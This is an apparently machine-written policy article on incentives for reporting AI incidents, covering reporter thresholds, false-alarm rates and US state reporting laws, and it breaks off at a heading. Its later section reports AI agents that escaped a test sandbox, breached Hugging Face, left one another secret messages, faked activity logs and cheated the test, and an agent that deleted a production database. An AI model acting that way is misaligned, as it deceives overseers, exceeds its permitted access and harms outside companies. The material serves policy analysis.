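# Incentive Design for AI Incident Reporting

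## What an AI incident report is and who files it

An AI incident report describes an event in which an AI system caused or could have caused harm, and is sent to someone who can check it or act on it. Aviation, nuclear power, medicine and other dangerous industries have collected incident reports for decades so that operators can learn from one another's failures. Similar arrangements are now emerging for AI. Several US states require the largest developers to report certain events, the leading companies exchange warnings, and volunteers keep public databases. All of these depend on a person or company deciding to file, and whoever decides stands to gain or lose by it. If the designers of a reporting system overlook these incentives, it will collect whichever reports people find convenient to send.

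### Incidents, near misses, false alarms and missed reports

People who study AI failures disagree about what the word "incident" covers. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, an OECD paper (Perset and Aranda, 2024), limits it to events that cause actual harm: injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. It calls an event that could plausibly lead to such harm a "hazard", a category that includes near misses. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts both harm events and near misses as incidents. Aviation uses the word in a third way, which the AI Incident Database's *Defining an "AI Incident"* illustrates with a small cockpit fire. The fire is an incident if the crew puts it out at once, and an accident if it burns someone first.

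The wider sense of "incident", which includes near misses, best suits the study of incentives because near misses are the easiest events to leave unreported. They may also be most of the events people can learn from. Wei and Heim cite a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety incidents did no harm, and a separate estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. Nobody knows whether the proportions are similar for AI.

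Four terms recur throughout the subject:

- An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or, in the wider sense, could have caused it. In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the entire production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, along with every backup, in nine seconds; the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) puts the resulting outage at 30 hours.
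- A near miss is an event that could have caused harm but did not. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, lists a driverless Zoox taxi that crossed into the opposing lane and stopped near oncoming traffic.
- A false alarm is a report of an incident that did not happen or does not matter. In March 2026 the chatbot Grok reportedly took a genuine video of Benjamin Netanyahu for an AI-generated fake, and anyone who then reported the video as an AI forgery was raising a false alarm.
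- A missed report is a real incident that nobody reports. OpenAI has said that the suspect in a school shooting in British Columbia in February 2026 had earlier described gun violence to ChatGPT. The company banned the account but, according to the AI Incident Database's *Large language model developers* page, contacted the police only after the attack.

An incident can occur before a product is on the market. Perset and Aranda count harm from the development of a system as well as from its use. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models under evaluation breached Hugging Face, a host for AI models. A flaw is a condition of the system rather than an event, and outside researchers often report flaws before anything has gone wrong.

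### From event to action

An incident report does good only if five steps follow the incident: someone notices it, judges it worth reporting and reports it, a receiver checks the report, and someone acts on it. Incidents can be lost at each step, and these losses multiply. If each step let through 80% of real incidents (an invented figure, for illustration), only 0.8⁵, or about a third, would lead to action.

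An AI incident is harder to notice than a cockpit fire. The AI Incident Database includes an allegation that hiring software from Eightfold AI secretly scored job applicants. Applicants cannot complain about a score they do not know exists.

In the British Columbia case, software flagged the chats and a review followed, but OpenAI did not alert the police because, by its account, it judged that the chats did not show a credible and imminent threat, which was its bar for doing so. Inside a company, a missed report will often look like one of many defensible decisions not to escalate, and it will be seen as an omission only in light of later events.

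Even a witness who is sure an incident occurred may not report it, because they are afraid or have nowhere to send a report. Wei and Heim note that not all model developers give users or the public a channel for reporting harm, and that existing forms do not always record what harm occurred.

After a report is filed, the recipient has to read it. The AI Incident Database reproduces a security researcher's timeline of trying to warn Cline, which makes an AI coding tool, about a serious flaw. The researcher reported it on 1 January 2026 and followed up on 8 January, 18 January and 7 February, but received only what looked like an automatic ticket number. On 9 February the researcher published the finding, and Cline fixed the flaw within the hour. The clean-up was incomplete, however, and on 17 February an intruder released an unauthorised version of the product.

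The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) concludes that having a way to receive reports does not generally ensure the capacity to act on them. False alarms also use up that capacity. If witnesses become more willing to report, fewer real incidents go unreported, but reviewers have to check more mistaken or trivial reports.

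### Who files, and what it costs them

The company that developed an AI system usually knows the most about its failures and has the most complicated motives. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a voluntary national reporting hub in the United States, argues that a company which reports earns public trust and some favour with enforcement agencies. A careful company has a further reason to want good statistics. Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, said in Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* that without them, the public will blame the whole sector, including its most responsible company, for the harm that the least responsible one does.

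These gains are rather diffuse, but cataloguing incidents exposes a company to a concrete legal risk. A plaintiff must establish a harm, and an incident catalogue is a written record of harms. McGregor (2026) warns in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* that such a catalogue may be subject to legal discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must hand over relevant documents. The organisations best able to explain AI failures are therefore also the most reluctant to document them. Many instead collect what McGregor calls "incident analogues", such as bug reports and user complaints, which contain some of the same information but are not labelled as incidents.

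Employees can see dangers that outsiders cannot. An employee who reports one may get it fixed before it hurts anyone, but may also lose their job or, because the industry is small, their career. Wei and Heim find that fear of identification and reprisal is a primary reason individuals in other industries don't report, and that this fear persists even when reporting is anonymous.

Outside researchers can gain reputation, and sometimes money, from a confirmed finding. They risk spending weeks on unpaid work, as the Cline researcher did, and may also face a legal threat.

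For users, the likely benefit of reporting a problem is a fix or a refund and the main drawback is the time it takes, so they tend to complain to whoever is easiest to reach. In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a faulty product had told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% and a government agency 10%. If AI users behave the same way, a regulator that waits for the public to write in will hear about a small part of the problems users know of, and a developer whose model runs inside another firm's product may hear about little more.

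Injured third parties, such as a person arrested because of a false face-recognition match, did not choose the system. They may win compensation or clear their name by filing a report, but doing so makes a painful episode public, and they often cannot tell which system was at fault.

The remaining group is the staff who review what automated monitors flag in users' chats or in an AI agent's actions. These reviewers gain almost nothing from raising one more correct alarm. They lose credibility with colleagues if they raise too many false ones, and they get the blame if they dismiss a flag that mattered.

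These groups see different parts of the same events, which is a reason to collect reports from several of them. For example, according to a study that Wei and Heim cite, the US system for recording collisions between aircraft and wildlife captures an estimated 91% of them. Most reports come through one central channel, but at least ten other channels contribute. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports and added detail to another 7% that had already come from elsewhere.

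### Who receives

A regulator can demand reports and punish failures to report, but that power also makes people wary of volunteering information to it. Wei and Heim cite research suggesting that some regulators also avoid soliciting reports that might reflect badly on their own performance.

A neutral body has no power to punish, so people can more easily trust it with an awkward admission. NASA has this role in aviation, where it collects confidential reports on behalf of the regulator. Croxton and colleagues would give the same role for AI to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US standards agency, at an estimated cost of $10–25 million a year. The weakness of a neutral body is that someone else has to enforce any changes its findings require.

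An industry exchange circulates warnings among competitors. The main one for advanced AI is the Frontier Model Forum, whose member firms signed a voluntary sharing agreement in March 2025. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI took part in the pilot. They share information about exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, and may use what they receive only for safety and security. The Forum holds that near misses and false positives often fall below the threshold for a formal report and fit better in voluntary channels like its own. Its members are the companies that a broad reporting duty would burden, so it has an interest in this position. The Forum's concern that a very low threshold buries serious reports also appears in the research on older industries that Wei and Heim review.

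A public database takes reports from anyone and publishes them, but its editors cannot compel a company to explain what happened. Of those who receive reports, the company is closest to the user and the only one that can repair the product directly, but it also has the strongest motive not to pass reports on.

When there are many receivers, a reporter has to know which one to approach. Wei and Heim count 22 US federal agencies with at least 45 separate, sometimes duplicate, requirements for reporting cybersecurity incidents. They contrast this with the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, a single point of contact that takes reports of oil spills, rail accidents and suspicious shipping and forwards each to the right agency.

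### What the public databases count

Much of what the public hears about how often AI incidents happen comes from databases compiled from news stories. The best known is the AI Incident Database, which McGregor began work on in 2018. Members of the public submit cases, and editors accept or reject them under rules that they extend as new kinds of cases appear. By late November 2026, the database's incident ID numbers had reached at least 1836, though the exact number of incidents may differ slightly.

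An event gets such a number only if someone outside the company learns of it, a journalist reports it, and an editor or volunteer finds the story. Atherton, who edits the database, acknowledges that the last condition affects what gets recorded. Between May and July 2026 the editors added 148 incidents, and at least fifteen concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people. The count was that high because Atherton had noticed reports of manipulated videos around an election there and then searched back through the local press. Atherton's earlier *AI Incident Roundup* (2026) describes similar searches of Balkan news sources for cases that the database had missed. The database is presumably also missing cases from countries where nobody has made such a search.

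Newsworthiness affects which kinds of harm the database records, as well as which places. According to an MIT tracker that classifies the database's entries, systems that generate video, voice or images now account for around half of the incidents. Reporters can easily write about a faked celebrity in an investment advertisement, which is meant to be seen, but they may never learn of an agent that quietly corrupts a company's accounts. The British Columbia shooting has 45 press reports attached to its entry, while many other entries have one.

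The total depends on how incidents are collected. The OECD's monitor, which gathers news reports automatically and includes hazards as well as incidents, listed about 19,565 entries in early December 2026, more than ten times the AI Incident Database's figure. Booth (2026), writing in *TIME*, used the AI Incident Database to show reports rising by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. The rise could reflect more harm, but it could also reflect wider use of AI, more interest from journalists or more work by editors. Calculating how often AI goes wrong would require a near-complete count of failures and a measure of how much people used the systems, which news stories don't provide.

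Aviation's public record is based on more thorough investigation than AI's. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of AI incident records, contrasts them with the databases of the US National Transportation Safety Board, where specialist teams investigate each case at length. The AI databases are still good evidence that a given kind of failure can happen, and often the only public evidence. Croxton and colleagues think these databases hold a small fraction of all incidents, which is plausible, though nobody knows the total.

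### A checklist for designers

Wei and Heim reviewed reporting systems in nine safety-critical US industries and reduced the design of such systems to seven choices. The options below come from their paper, which the research organisation RAND has posted among its publications.

| Choice | Options | What it means for a possible reporter |
|---|---|---|
| Policy goal | Learning from failures, or holding someone accountable | The prospect of a fine discourages voluntary reports |
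| Who submits and who receives | Users, victims, third parties, companies, employees, governments | People speak more freely to a body that cannot punish them |
| Type of incident | Safety, rights, security | News of a security flaw can help attackers, so it needs discreet handling |
| How far the risk has gone | Hazard, situation (a hazard exposed to the outside world), near miss, harm event | A near miss may leave no victim to complain, so it depends on a willing witness |
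| Enforcement | Voluntary or mandatory | A legal duty puts a price on silence |
| Anonymity | Open, confidential, anonymous | Anonymity eases fear but makes follow-up questions difficult or impossible |
| Action after the report | Sharing information, public disclosure, audit, regulatory action | Reporters who see no result have less reason to file again |

The choices depend on one another. A system meant for learning from incidents works best when reports are voluntary, names stay hidden and the receiver cannot punish. A system meant for accountability usually needs a legal duty to report, a regulator and a named company that can be held responsible. Wei and Heim found few systems that pursue both goals, and suggest that a government that wants both may need two systems. They studied only American cases and did not weigh the costs of reporting systems against the benefits. Their checklist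 therefore covers the decisions a designer has to make, but not whether the resulting system would be worthwhile.

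## Calculating when someone will report

Someone who suspects that an AI system has failed can report it or keep quiet, and usually has to choose without knowing whether the suspicion is correct. Economists compare such options by expected value, which they calculate by multiplying the payoff of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. The comparison yields a reporting threshold, which is how sure a person must be that the incident is real for reporting to have a higher expected value than keeping quiet.

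### Deriving the threshold

The calculation needs six quantities:

- p is the reporter's belief that the incident is real, from 0 (impossible) to 1 (certain).
- R is the reward for reporting a real incident, in money, credit or anything else the reporter values.
- C is the extra cost if the incident turns out not to be real, such as lost credibility.
- k is the cost of filing at all, whether or not the reporter is right. It includes time, paperwork and the annoyance of a manager.
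- q is the chance that someone later discovers that the witness kept silent about a real incident.
- S is the sanction that follows such a discovery.

A reporter who files pays k whatever happens. With probability p the incident is real and they gain R. With probability 1 − p it is not, and they lose C. The expected payoff from filing is therefore pR − (1 − p)C − k. Silence costs nothing if there was no incident, but if there was one the witness suffers S with probability q, so the expected payoff from silence is −pqS. Filing pays when

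pR − (1 − p)C − k > −pqS.

Collecting the terms that contain p gives p(R + C + qS) > C + k, and so

p > (C + k) / (R + C + qS).

The numerator is the reporter's loss from a false alarm. The denominator is that loss plus the net gain from reporting a real incident, R + qS − k, and the two k's cancel. The units are arbitrary because multiplying every payoff by ten doesn't change the threshold.

*The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) set out a similar rule for deciding when doctors should treat a patient whose diagnosis is uncertain. *A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) gives a version for reporting by staff in Britain's National Health Service. It has the same form as the formula above with the penalty for silence set to zero.

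If k is larger than R + qS, the threshold is above 1, and even a witness who is certain will not report. C does not matter here, because someone who is certain sees no risk of a false alarm. At the other extreme, some people gain from any alarm, true or false, as a company might from suspicion of a rival's product. Such a private benefit counts as a negative k. If the benefit is larger than C, the threshold falls below zero, and these people gain even by filing reports they know to be false.

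### An engineer, a compliance officer and a bounty hunter

The payoffs below are invented, but each set resembles a position that real reporters occupy.

| Reporter | R | C | k | qS | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer | 0 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5/3, so never reports |
| Compliance officer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 100 | 1% |
| Bounty hunter | 500 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.2% |
| Engineer, with lower costs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 67% |
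| Engineer, with lower costs and a reward | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 22% |

The engineer works for an AI developer, gets no reward for reporting, and annoys a manager by filing any report. The threshold of 5/3 is above 1, so no amount of evidence will lead the engineer to report. Removing all the blame for false alarms (C = 0) would not change this, because k would still exceed R + qS. Cutting k alone to 0.5 lowers the threshold to 83%, and cutting C to 0.5 as well lowers it to 67%. It therefore matters whether retaliation falls on everyone who reports, and so belongs in k, or only on those who prove wrong, and so belongs in C.

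The compliance officer risks a heavy penalty for failing to report an incident but none for a false alarm, so they report even when 98% sure that nothing happened. Banks that face similar penalties also report defensively. The bounty hunter, an outsider paid for finding flaws, does best by submitting anything with more than a 1-in-500 chance of success.

Real programmes can attract many hopeful reports. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays whistleblowers 10–30% of the penalties that result from their tips. In the 2024 financial year, it received about 24,980 tips and made awards to 47 people, according to figures quoted in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026). That is one award for roughly every 530 tips. This ratio does not measure precision, because a true tip may lead to no penalty and an award may relate to a tip from an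 earlier year.

The formula assumes that the receiver will recognise a report of a real incident as true. Ercole instead uses the probability that managers will uphold the report, which can be low even when the reporter is certain of the facts. To account for both kinds of doubt, let v be the chance that the receiver upholds a true report, and suppose that having a true report rejected harms the reporter as much as raising a false alarm. The threshold becomes (C + k) / (v(R + C) + qS). For the engineer with lower costs and a reward, the threshold rises from 22% to 36% if the receiver upholds only half of true reports, and to 74% if the receiver upholds only a tenth.

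Such doubts are common. Among the 30 whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied, at least 40% had doubted that anyone would act on their report. *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, a campaign post that draws on interviews with current and former insiders, says that many employees at AI companies don't know, understand or trust the internal reporting system. An employee who doesn't know about a company's protections will act as though they didn't exist, so a reform changes the threshold only once employees know about it and trust it.

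### The receiver's threshold

Whoever receives a report has to decide whether to check it. If a check costs K, catching a real incident is worth V, and the report has probability p of being right, checking is worthwhile when pV > K, or p > K/V. A regulator that spends 10 units on a check and values a real catch at 200 should want people to report every suspicion that has more than a 5% chance of being right.

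The designer's aim is to make the two thresholds meet:

(C + k) / (R + C + qS) = K / V.

If a reporter's threshold is higher than the receiver's, they will not report some suspicions the receiver would want to check. If it is lower, they will send some reports that are not worth checking. With a receiver's threshold of 5%, the engineer, whose threshold is 22%, still reports too little, while the compliance officer and the bounty hunter both report too much.

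Each reporter needs a different correction. The engineer would reach 5% if the reward rose from 3 to 18.5, or if the reward stayed at 3 and C and k both fell to about 0.1. The compliance officer's expected sanction would have to fall from 100 to 20. The bounty hunter would have to lose about 25 on each failed report, which a deposit could achieve. A single policy for all three would work badly. For example, paying everyone a reward of 18.5 would make the compliance officer's reports even less selective.

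V is hard to set because the receiver may not value a catch as highly as the people the incident could harm do. In Ercole's model, hospital managers investigate a report if the cost is less than the sum of the credit they expect if the report proves genuine, the liability they would face if a refusal to investigate came to light, and the future harm an investigation would prevent. Managers who expect to change jobs soon give little weight to the liability and the future harm, so they turn down reports that patients would want them to pursue. A company that checks reports about its own product may have similar reasons to set V too low.

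Herzog (2016) observes in *Misses vs. False Alarms in High-Stakes Decisions* that decision-makers in health care often cannot or will not state how they trade off misses against false alarms. The receiver's threshold for checking reports makes that trade-off explicit. A body that checks only reports with at least a 50% chance of being true is acting as if catching a real problem were worth just twice the resources a check takes.

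K can change too. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* describes two thresholds. The doctor leaves the patient alone below the lower one, treats at once above the upper one, and orders a test in between. Triage of incident reports can work the same way, with a quick first check for weak suspicions and a full investigation for those that pass it. This lets the receiver accept weaker suspicions, but only if it has enough staff for the first checks. Beri and Baker cite criticism that the SEC had only 30–50 people to sift tens of thousands of tips a year.

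### Why most alarms about rare incidents are false

Suppose that one event in every 1,000 is a real incident, that reporters notice and report 90% of real incidents, and that they mistakenly report 1% of harmless events. Among 100,000 events, 100 are real incidents, and reporters report 90 of them. The other 99,900 are harmless, and reporters report 999 of them. The receiver gets 1,089 reports, of which 90 describe real incidents, a precision of about 8%.

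Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the general result. If b is the base rate, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, then

precision = bd / (bd + (1 − b)f).

When b is small, precision depends heavily on the false-alarm rate f. Cutting f from 1% to 0.1% would raise precision from 8% to 47%, while perfect detection would raise it only to 9%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives the same formula and warns that a system can look accurate overall while most of its alarms are false.

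Automated monitors of AI agents already have this problem. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) tested software that flags failed runs by an AI agent doing airline and retail tasks. The detector's precision was between 0.97 and 0.99, but 144 of the 165 runs in the test data were failures. A deployed agent would fail far less often, which would lower the precision. At a setting that catches 63% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good runs, precision would be 25% if one run in 20 failed and 6% if one in 100 did. A vendor's precision figure is therefore of little use without the failure rate in the test data.

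A precision of 8% may still be acceptable. For the regulator that pays 10 for a check and gains 200 from a catch, checking all 1,089 reports costs 10,890, and the 90 catches are worth 18,000. But a large group of those reports may not be worth checking. If half the reports came from people with a 1% threshold, the regulator might do better to skip the weakest of those reports, even though checking every report yields a net gain.

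The calculation also assumes that the regulator can carry out 1,089 checks. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* recommends choosing a detector's threshold based on how many alerts the operations team can handle. This makes sense when staff numbers are fixed, because checking a false alarm then means leaving something else unchecked.

### Willingness to report and the ability to tell

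Signal detection theory, which engineers first developed for electronic signals in the 1950s, separates two reasons why one person raises more alarms than another. *Psychological Science Can Improve Diagnostic Decisions* (Swets, Dawes and Monahan, 2000) explains it with a test for glaucoma, an eye disease. Diseased eyes tend to have higher pressure than healthy ones, but the two ranges overlap, so some readings could come from either. The doctor picks a cut-off and treats every reading above it as disease. A lower cut-off catches more disease but also raises more false alarms. Catching more disease while raising fewer false alarms requires a better test, with less overlap between the ranges.

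They also give an example from breast cancer screening. A radiologist who acts on a 5% probability of cancer might catch 80 of every 100 cancers and wrongly alarm 20 of every 100 healthy women. At a 2% probability, the same radiologist would catch 95 cancers and alarm 50 healthy women. *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* describes d′ ("d-prime"), a statistic researchers use to measure how well someone can tell two groups apart. They convert the detection rate and the false-alarm rate into positions on a bell curve and subtract the second from the first. The result is 1.68 at the 5% threshold and 1.64 at the 2% threshold, so the radiologist's ability is practically the same at both, and the detection and false-alarm rates differ because the threshold changed.

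The number of extra false alarms for each extra cancer found depends on the base rate. If one woman in 100 has cancer, then among 10,000 women the lower threshold finds 15 more cancers and falsely alarms 2,970 more healthy women, or 198 for each extra cancer.

Rewards and penalties affect how readily people report, just as the choice of cut-off affects how readily a radiologist diagnoses a condition. If an AI developer pays its engineers to report, it should expect both more reports of real incidents and more false alarms. Swets and colleagues give a formula for the best cut-off, expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if the condition is present than if it is absent. The required ratio is the odds against the condition multiplied by the stakes when it is absent, divided by the stakes when it is present. With one real incident in 1,000 events and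 the payoffs in the table above, the bounty hunter needs evidence only twice as likely to come from a real incident as from a harmless event. The compliance officer needs a ratio of about 10, the engineer with lower costs and a reward about 285, and the engineer with lower costs alone about 2,000.

People do shift their thresholds this way, at least in the laboratory. *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases in distinct cortical areas* describes two experiments, with 43 and 39 participants, on stimuli that people could barely feel. Participants needed less evidence to report a stimulus if they had just learned that one was likely.

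Better evidence and training improve discrimination. In a study that Swets and colleagues describe, six general radiologists judged 118 mammograms unaided. Months later they judged them again, using both a checklist of the features that specialists had found informative and a computer's estimate of the probability of cancer. Their accuracy rose from 0.81 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. For AI incidents, the equivalents would be good logs, forms with fields for the facts that separate real failures from apparent ones, and examples of both.

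Incentives can also affect the evidence, because a reporter can often investigate further before deciding whether to report. An engineer who will lose credibility over a false alarm has a reason to reproduce the fault first. Some penalty for careless reports can therefore improve the evidence as well as raise the threshold for reporting, provided that investigating takes little effort and the delay does no harm.

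### What the formula leaves out

Taken literally, the formula implies that nobody reports without a reward or the threat of a penalty. Fiorin (2021), in *Reporting Peers' Wrongdoing*, tested this in a field experiment with 2,040 employees of the Afghan Ministry of Education, who answered a confidential phone survey about their colleagues' attendance. Fiorin offered a randomly chosen group money for each colleague they reported absent. Also at random, some employees heard that the ministry might see their reports and punish absentees, while others received a promise that it would not see them. The share of employees who reported a recent absence was as follows:

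| | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might be punished | 15% | 10% |
| No risk of punishment | 6% | 12% |

Without payment, employees reported more often when a report could have consequences, which suggests that many of them wanted the absences to stop. Payment almost doubled reporting when a report could not hurt anyone, but cut it by about a third when a report could. In a later survey, 42% of respondents thought unpaid reporting was wrong, and 69% thought paid reporting was wrong. The rewards did not make the reports less accurate. Three-quarters of the employees thought that reporting might get them into trouble, and they were about 8 percentage points less likely to report than the others.

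One way to repair the formula is to add the satisfaction of doing the right thing to R. Suppose the engineer with lower costs gets 5 units of satisfaction from reporting a real incident, which puts the threshold at 15%. The company then offers a reward worth 3 units, but the reward makes reporting feel like betraying a colleague for money, and the satisfaction vanishes. The threshold rises to 22%, so the company gets fewer reports despite the reward.

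It is unclear how often rewards backfire. An experiment in *Hijacking the Moral Imperative* also found that incentive programmes could, in certain contexts, lead to less reporting than offering no reward. But in *Motivating Whistleblowers*, a laboratory study by Butler, Serra and Spagnolo (2017), rewards increased whistleblowing and did little to displace other motives. Money may have backfired in Fiorin's study because the employees worked in close-knit communities and knew the people their reports would harm, ties that an outside researcher reporting a flaw in a chatbot does not have.

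Beri and Baker found apparent moral motives in at least 26 of their 30 cases and financial ones in 8. Their sample consists of well-known whistleblowers, only four of whom used a legal process that could have paid them, so it cannot show how money would have affected people who stayed silent. In *The power of moral concerns in predicting whistleblowing decisions*, Dungan, Young and Waytz (2019) describe as mixed the earlier evidence that whistleblowers act mainly from moral concerns. Loyalty and the wish to fit in discourage reporting. Social pressure weighed against reporting in at least 47% of Beri and Baker's cases, and in the formula it would count towards k.

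People also misjudge odds. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) summarises the evidence behind prospect theory, which holds that people tend to treat very small probabilities as larger than they are and to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size. R and qS are interchangeable in the formula, but a remote chance of a heavy sanction may frighten a compliance officer more than its expected value warrants.

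Reporters may not have a stable threshold either. *Survey on Reporting of Child Abuse by Pediatricians* (Berthold, Clemens et al., 2022) compared 1,249 paediatricians in Pennsylvania, where the law requires them to report suspected abuse, with 1,581 in Germany, where it does not. 69% of the Americans and 78% of the Germans said that "reasonable suspicion", or its German equivalent, requires a probability of abuse of 50% or more. Yet most also said that abuse could rank between second and fifth on their list of possible explanations and still meet the standard, although anything with a probability above 50% must rank first. Answers varied more within each country than between the two. The national comparison is weak, because the German response rate was only 9% and the American survey took place about 15 years earlier, but the contradictions appear in both samples. A rule requiring AI engineers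 to report on "reasonable suspicion" would probably produce a similar spread of thresholds.

Finally, the formula assumes that each witness decides alone. In Ercole's model, colleagues decide whether to support a report partly by guessing what the others will do. Those who testify expose their own conduct to scrutiny, and they also risk having supported a report that managers reject. The weight of that second risk in a colleague's decision is s/(1 − s), where s is the share of colleagues whose support managers need to see before they act. The weight is 1 if managers need half of them and 9 if they need 90%, so a demanding standard of corroboration can deter people who privately believe the report from supporting it. Protecting the original reporter lowers that person's threshold for reporting but doesn't change the risks to colleagues, so the model predicts that stronger job protection can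 increase the number of reports without increasing the number that managers uphold.

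## Defining what AI companies must report

A law that penalizes companies for failing to report incidents changes their incentives only for the incidents it covers. The definition of a reportable incident therefore matters at least as much as the fine or the deadline. The definition shared by three American states had its first serious test in July 2026, when OpenAI's AI models broke into another company's systems. That definition probably did not require OpenAI to tell anyone about the break-in.

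### Who learned of the Hugging Face breach, and when

On 16 July 2026, the model host Hugging Face announced in a *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that an autonomous AI agent had broken into part of its infrastructure. The company had reported the attack to law enforcement and promised to contact any customers or partners whose data the agent had accessed. It did not know which model was used in the attack.

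The models' developer, OpenAI, did not know either until 20 July, when staff investigating a security alert from the day before connected the company's own agents to the breach, according to its later account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) explained that the models had been taking an internal test of hacking ability, and gave only preliminary findings. A week later, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, and OpenAI added seven bullet points to its own statement and promised more "in the coming weeks", according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI's fuller account came out on 26 August, alongside a separate report by METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study the behaviour of AI systems.

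The August account put the first signs of trouble much earlier, in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they should not have been able to. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not grasp the significance of this, and testing resumed. Some people at OpenAI therefore knew relevant facts almost two months before the public heard anything. It is harder to establish why nobody connected those facts, because the outside investigators accepted limits on what they could examine. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, they looked at 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, and agreed not to study how effective OpenAI's safeguards were or how well it had investigated and fixed the problem.

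### Testing the case against the state definition

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 all require frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable models, to report "critical safety incidents". The three laws define the term identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, point out. It covers four kinds of event:

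- Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or alters or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
- A catastrophic risk turns into actual harm. "Catastrophic" means death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
- A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk".

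The first three require actual harm, partly because of a late concession in California. Amendments there limited some of the categories to events that hurt someone and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, according to a committee analysis from the California Assembly (2025).

The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so only the fourth category could apply. Arnold and Llerena considered that category's elements in July, when much of the evidence was still missing.

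They thought the agents might have deceived OpenAI, since the agents got around its restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers. But the agents might instead have been using every available means to solve the task, without hiding anything. The August reports make deception look more likely. According to Mission Local's summary of METR's findings, the agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their activity logs, which is close to what people ordinarily mean by subverting monitoring.

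KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reads the law's exception for evaluations as covering the kind of test OpenAI was running. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly. The test was meant to elicit hacking inside a closed environment and, as far as they knew, was not designed to elicit deception of OpenAI or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the text better, because the exception covers only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour itself.

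The requirement of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Almost any gain in capability adds to that risk in some sense, and Arnold and Llerena consider a break-in with little financial loss far from mass injury. But OpenAI's own description of the incident points to increased risk. The company called it a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents can now take dangerous actions that no human directed.

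An event must meet all three elements of the definition before a company has to report it. If the company's lawyer gave each element a 70% chance of being met, and treated them as independent, the chance that the company had to report would be only 34%.

California's officials concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the hack. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which receives the reports, testified that the hack "did not meet the threshold". A spokesperson told Mission Local that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Snow testified 16 days before the full reports came out. A 15-day deadline running from 20 July would have required OpenAI to decide even sooner, by 4 August. Arnold and Llerena object that a company must establish deception and increased risk before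 it has to report, although incident reports are meant to help establish such things.

### What California receives

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, and may amend the report later. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

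The report need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved the company's internal use of a model. A company could comply without reporting any of the details Arnold and Llerena wanted to know after the Hugging Face breach: how hard the test environment had been to escape, what instructions the models had received, how long OpenAI took to notice, and whether it had seen anything similar before.

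The reports are exempt from California's public records law. The state may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other agencies, but must first weigh the risks to trade secrets and security. Members of the public can also file confidentially through the same Cal OES portal. Cal OES must review developers' reports and may review those from the public.

A violation can cost up to $1 million, according to the law firm O'Melveny, and the state Attorney General enforces the penalty. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, though smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report.

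California has not published how many reports it has received. The law requires annual summaries, anonymised and aggregated, starting in January 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying". A count of zero would not settle that question, because the law's definition of an incident is so narrow that a company could have many problems in a year and still have nothing to report.

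A second reporting requirement might catch some of what the definition misses. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally. But each company decides what its assessments cover. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company has a reason to look less hard for risks if its duty to report depends on what a risk assessment finds and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment.

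### The European duty

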